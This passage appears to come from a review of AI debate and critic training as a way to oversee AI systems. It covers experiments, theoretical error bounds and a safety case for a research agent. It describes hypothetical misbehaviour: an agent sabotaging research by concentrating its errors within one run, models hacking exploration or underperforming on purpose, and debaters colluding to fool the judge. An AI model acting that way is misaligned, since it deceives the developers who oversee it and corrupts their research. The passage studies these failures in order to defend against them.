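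Arcadia Alignment describes the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on this tree, but the critique gives the wrong number. The correct answer is 5: one step to the first endpoint, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other. The critique still led the judge to the right verdict.

The study can't settle whether training the critic is worthwhile, because the debaters didn't reason before answering and the main results used a judge that replied with a single word. Best-of-N also selects arguments for each problem separately, so unlike training, it can't develop a trick that works on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found signs that fooling a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A fixed critic may be enough only until the proposer learns to get past it. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics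 that weren't trained alongside the proposer did no better than the judge alone.

Training the critic worked well in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where persuasion earned no reward. The critic names one possible failure, such as a wrong fact in a biography or a test a program might not pass, and an external checker determines whether the critic is right. The critic is rewarded only if the proposer's work fails the check. A Qwen model trained this way to write eight-sentence biographies reached a factual precision of 88.9%, up from 65.3% before training. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Trained critics also did better than fixed ones.

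Capital letters and long speeches don't affect a checker like this, but it needs a reference source or a program that can be run, and debate is meant for questions that have neither. Recursion is supposed to narrow such questions to a point that somebody can check. The mathematics experiments didn't use recursion. Prover-estimator debate does, but Guan and Hou's attempt to train it produced no clear learning.

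### Relying on a trained system when no debate is run

Without a critic, a user who relies on the proposer's answer is trusting what training did to the proposer. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set out what would have to be true for this to be safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

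The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

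Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so even innocent mistakes count as dishonest. They concluded in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. Experiments since then support parts of the argument.

Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This is evidence that training had stabilized, but not that the debaters had found the best strategies. A critic may still be missing errors it could have exposed.

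Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show why this matters. In one of their examples, the critic always gives a reply that lets a wrong answer stand. The proposer may then win every round with the same wrong answer and never have a reason to change it. They prove that when the judge follows the correct rule:

number of wrong answers ≤ proposer's losses + critic's avoidable losses

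The critic's avoidable losses are debates it lost but could have won with a better reply. If the proposer loses 30 debates and the critic has 50 avoidable losses, at most 80 answers are wrong. Developers can count the proposer's losses, but they can't count the critic's avoidable losses without knowing which answers a better critic could have refuted. Lechner and colleagues also construct a case where opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

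A model might also deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues conclude in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that this is a possible failure of reinforcement learning with sufficiently capable models. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates can slow a model's recovery from deliberate underperformance. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

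The claim that there are few errors at equilibrium has mainly theoretical support, from protocols that reward correct answers when arguments are stable and the judge is reliable. But judges make mistakes, and Lechner and colleagues show that in one simple case every wrong verdict leads to at least 1.5 wrong answers on average, even if the debaters cooperate. In harder cases, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to the judge's errors multiplied by the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, but a judge with a systematic bias could come close to them.

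Even at its peak accuracy, debate left about a quarter of the answers in the mathematics experiment wrong. Most of those errors probably happened because the problems were hard, since training on true answers still left almost 23% wrong. But the safety case requires a low error rate whatever causes the errors, and nobody has measured one for open-ended research.

Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the system while it is in use, through debates about its answers and actions. People could act on an answer before its debate had any effect, but the training would correct errors over time. None of the training experiments tested this kind of continued training. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems of the same kind, which is little evidence of how a model would perform on different tasks or whether it would behave differently once it believed training was over.

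A developer who follows their plan to freeze the model and drop the critic would need other evidence for this claim. Running an occasional debate on a finished answer could help, but Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge.

The claim of limited harm depends more on the setting than on debate. Buhl and colleagues would estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires and compare that with how many the error rate allows. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The agent averages ten bad actions per run. If they are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million.

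However, the average would also be ten if one run in three contained 30 errors and the others contained none. An agent trying to sabotage research would have a reason to concentrate its errors like this. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate between runs, but doesn't stop errors from clustering within a single run. The developers therefore need a limit on the errors in each run, which an average error rate doesn't provide.

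As a further safeguard, Buhl and colleagues would debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five debates is about 0.03%. But if it passes because the judge has a weakness that a debater exploits every time, repeating the debate adds little protection.
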